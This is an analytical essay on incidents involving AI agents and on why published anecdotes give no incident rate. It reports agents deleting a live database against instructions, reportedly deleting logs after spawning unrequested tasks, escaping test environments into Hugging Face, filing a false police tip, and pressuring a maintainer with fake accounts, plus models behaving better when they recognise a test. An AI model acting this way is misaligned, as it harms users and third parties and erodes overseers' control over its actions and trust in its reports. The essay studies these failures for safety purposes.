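Few accounts of runaway costs have been published, and most are second-hand. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells one from a report on business risks by Google Cloud and its security firm, Mandiant. An unnamed financial-services company had an agent that reconciled anomalies in its accounts. The agent came to a corrupted record, and the tool that should have formatted the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the problem, made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an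 hour and ran up a bill of about $50,000. It also disrupted live transactions, because it had permission to write directly to the company's billing databases.

This is the retry loop described earlier, but much more expensive. The agent made more than four calls a second, at about $3.30 each. Most single loops can't call a large model that fast, so probably either several were running at once or many of the calls went to other paid services.

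The account mentions no limit on calls or spending, and it does not explain how anyone noticed. At $50,000 an hour, an alert set at $1,000 would have gone off after 72 seconds. The agent would have spent about $8,300 more if someone had taken ten minutes to read the alert and stop it. Churchill argues that only a cap the software checks before each paid call would have helped. His company runs its own fleet of agents and promotes that approach, but the arithmetic supports his argument.

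In the second case, the money went on servers instead of tokens. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) reports that in May 2026 someone gave an agent access to an Amazon cloud account and asked it to scan DN42, a network that hobbyists run to practise the technology behind internet routing. A server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. The agent planned for five large servers with 48 processors each, and the bill reached $6,531.30 in about a day.

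Most of the bill came from a fault in how the agent handled errors. Whenever a deployment failed, it started the whole set of servers again without removing the existing ones. The oversized plan itself called for five servers at roughly $2 an hour each, which cost about $240 a day, a twenty-seventh of the total. A limit on the number of servers in the account would have stopped the repeated launches after the first or second attempt, but there was no such limit, no spending cap and no request for approval.

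The operator found the charges about a day later and shut the agent down. Amazon reduced the bill to $1,894, and the operator asked the DN42 community for donations. Community members had noticed the traffic and tried to get the agent to stop, but they had no control over it or its servers and could only send it messages. Cross describes the agent's failure to stop as resistance to shutdown, but the operator's controls worked when they were used.

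The third case is larger, but the evidence for it is weaker. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports that on 10 July 2026 a user asked Codex to check the interface of one part of a product. The agent, running on a test version of the software, reportedly started 826 further tasks, switched to a more expensive model and moved on to security, billing and release work that nobody had requested. The user, who had set no spending limit, made the story public in September.

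The $78,000 is an estimate rather than a billed amount, and most of the logs are missing. Cross says the agent deleted them. The surviving records are hard to interpret. They show 147.9 billion tokens for one group of 104 tasks, or about 1.4 billion per task. That is about 17 times what the 1,000-turn run with compaction would read in the earlier example, so the counters may have included the same tokens more than once.

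If the account is right, the task grew in scope and then spread across multiple subagents. Codex's default depth limit might not have prevented this, because it does not cap how many subagents the main agent starts.

### Actions that nobody wanted

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. It still deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

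Only an instruction in the conversation protected the database. The agent had permission to write to live data, so nothing stopped the command when the model generated it. Lemkin found out during the session, when the agent acknowledged what it had done. It told him that the data could not be restored, but he tried a rollback and recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones automatically, which restricts what the agent can reach instead of relying on an instruction.

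AI companies' own agents have also acted outside their intended limits. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that during tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, the model worked around existing restrictions when it should have stopped.

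In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little damage. According to *Fortune*, the police called the two months it took to detect and report the case "unacceptable". Tracking the run's cost or counting its turns would not have revealed the false tip. Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal tests.

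The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a more serious incident in the same month. During a security test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports no resulting harm. The model had internet access and its usual cyber safeguards were off, so it could reach people who had nothing to do with the test.

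When the institute later replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though it often answered, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. This is direct evidence against relying on a model's stated judgement to bound its effects, since a developer who had asked the model beforehand whether it would attack might well have been reassured.

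On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that hosts training environments and then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, which it links to an incident at Hugging Face. Cross reports that OpenAI's agents left their test environments and broke into Hugging Face's systems in that incident.

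In August, OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure environments. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59.2%, but other models with fewer restrictions took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Tightening the limits on one model's agents therefore left the total amount of work in these training runs almost the same.

### Why incidents don't give a rate

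A single well-documented incident proves that an agent can delete a live database against instructions. But estimating how likely this is requires the number of runs in which it didn't happen, and nobody publishes that number alongside the incidents.

The missing number matters because agents are used on a very large scale. In a later study, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, and reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. If that average applies to these people, together they use it for 4.7 million hours a week. An accident that happened once in a million hours would then happen to this group about five times a week, which is enough to produce alarming stories regularly even though the product almost never fails in this way.

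Public reports can also understate the risk, because most incidents probably never become public. If N is the number of runs, p the chance of a serious incident in each, and r the share of incidents that somebody notices and reports, the number of public reports is about N × p × r. Ten reports from 100 million runs would put p × r at about one in 10 million, and p would be higher than that if some incidents went unreported.

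| Share of serious incidents that become public (r) | Actual number of serious incidents | Chance per run (p) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 10 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The same ten reports could come from a product that is safer than most office software or from one that no company should connect to its accounts. Because r is unknown, more anecdotes do little to show which it is.

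Some kinds of incident are also more likely to become public than others. Someone will eventually notice a large overspend when the bill arrives, but a wrong entry in a customer database may never be noticed. Companies have reasons not to disclose incidents, and the financial-services company in the Google Cloud and Mandiant report remains anonymous. People who lost $40 to a stuck run rarely write about it. The published cases are therefore skewed towards large, visible and slightly absurd losses, and a developer who prepares only for those may overlook less noticeable ones.

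Cross cites an April 2026 report in which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, said that most businesses that run agents had at least one agent-related incident in the past year. Company surveys like this don't measure how often runs lead to incidents, because a business with one incident in ten runs counts the same as a business with one in a million. The businesses that use agents most are also the most likely to have had an incident, even if each of their runs is unusually safe.

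Incidents during tests may overstate or understate how often agents misbehave in everyday use. Testers look for situations in which a model may misbehave, and the UK institute had turned off protections that ordinary customers have, so misbehaviour was more likely than in everyday use. But when the institute replayed its scenario with newer Claude models, they attacked less and more often stated that they were being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, tests will make it look better than it is. Nobody has measured the size of either effect.

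The usage studies from Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, counted runs, hours and tool calls by the million but did not track what damage those runs caused. Anthropic found that 0.8% of a large sample of actions looked irreversible, but it does not know how many of them the user regretted.

A company can close the gap for its own agents by checking a random sample of ordinary runs, including those that nobody complained about. This takes far more work than reading complaints, because reviewers have to inspect the files, accounts and messages the agent touched as well as its final message. They will still miss effects that appear only after the check, like the failed backups in the earlier example.
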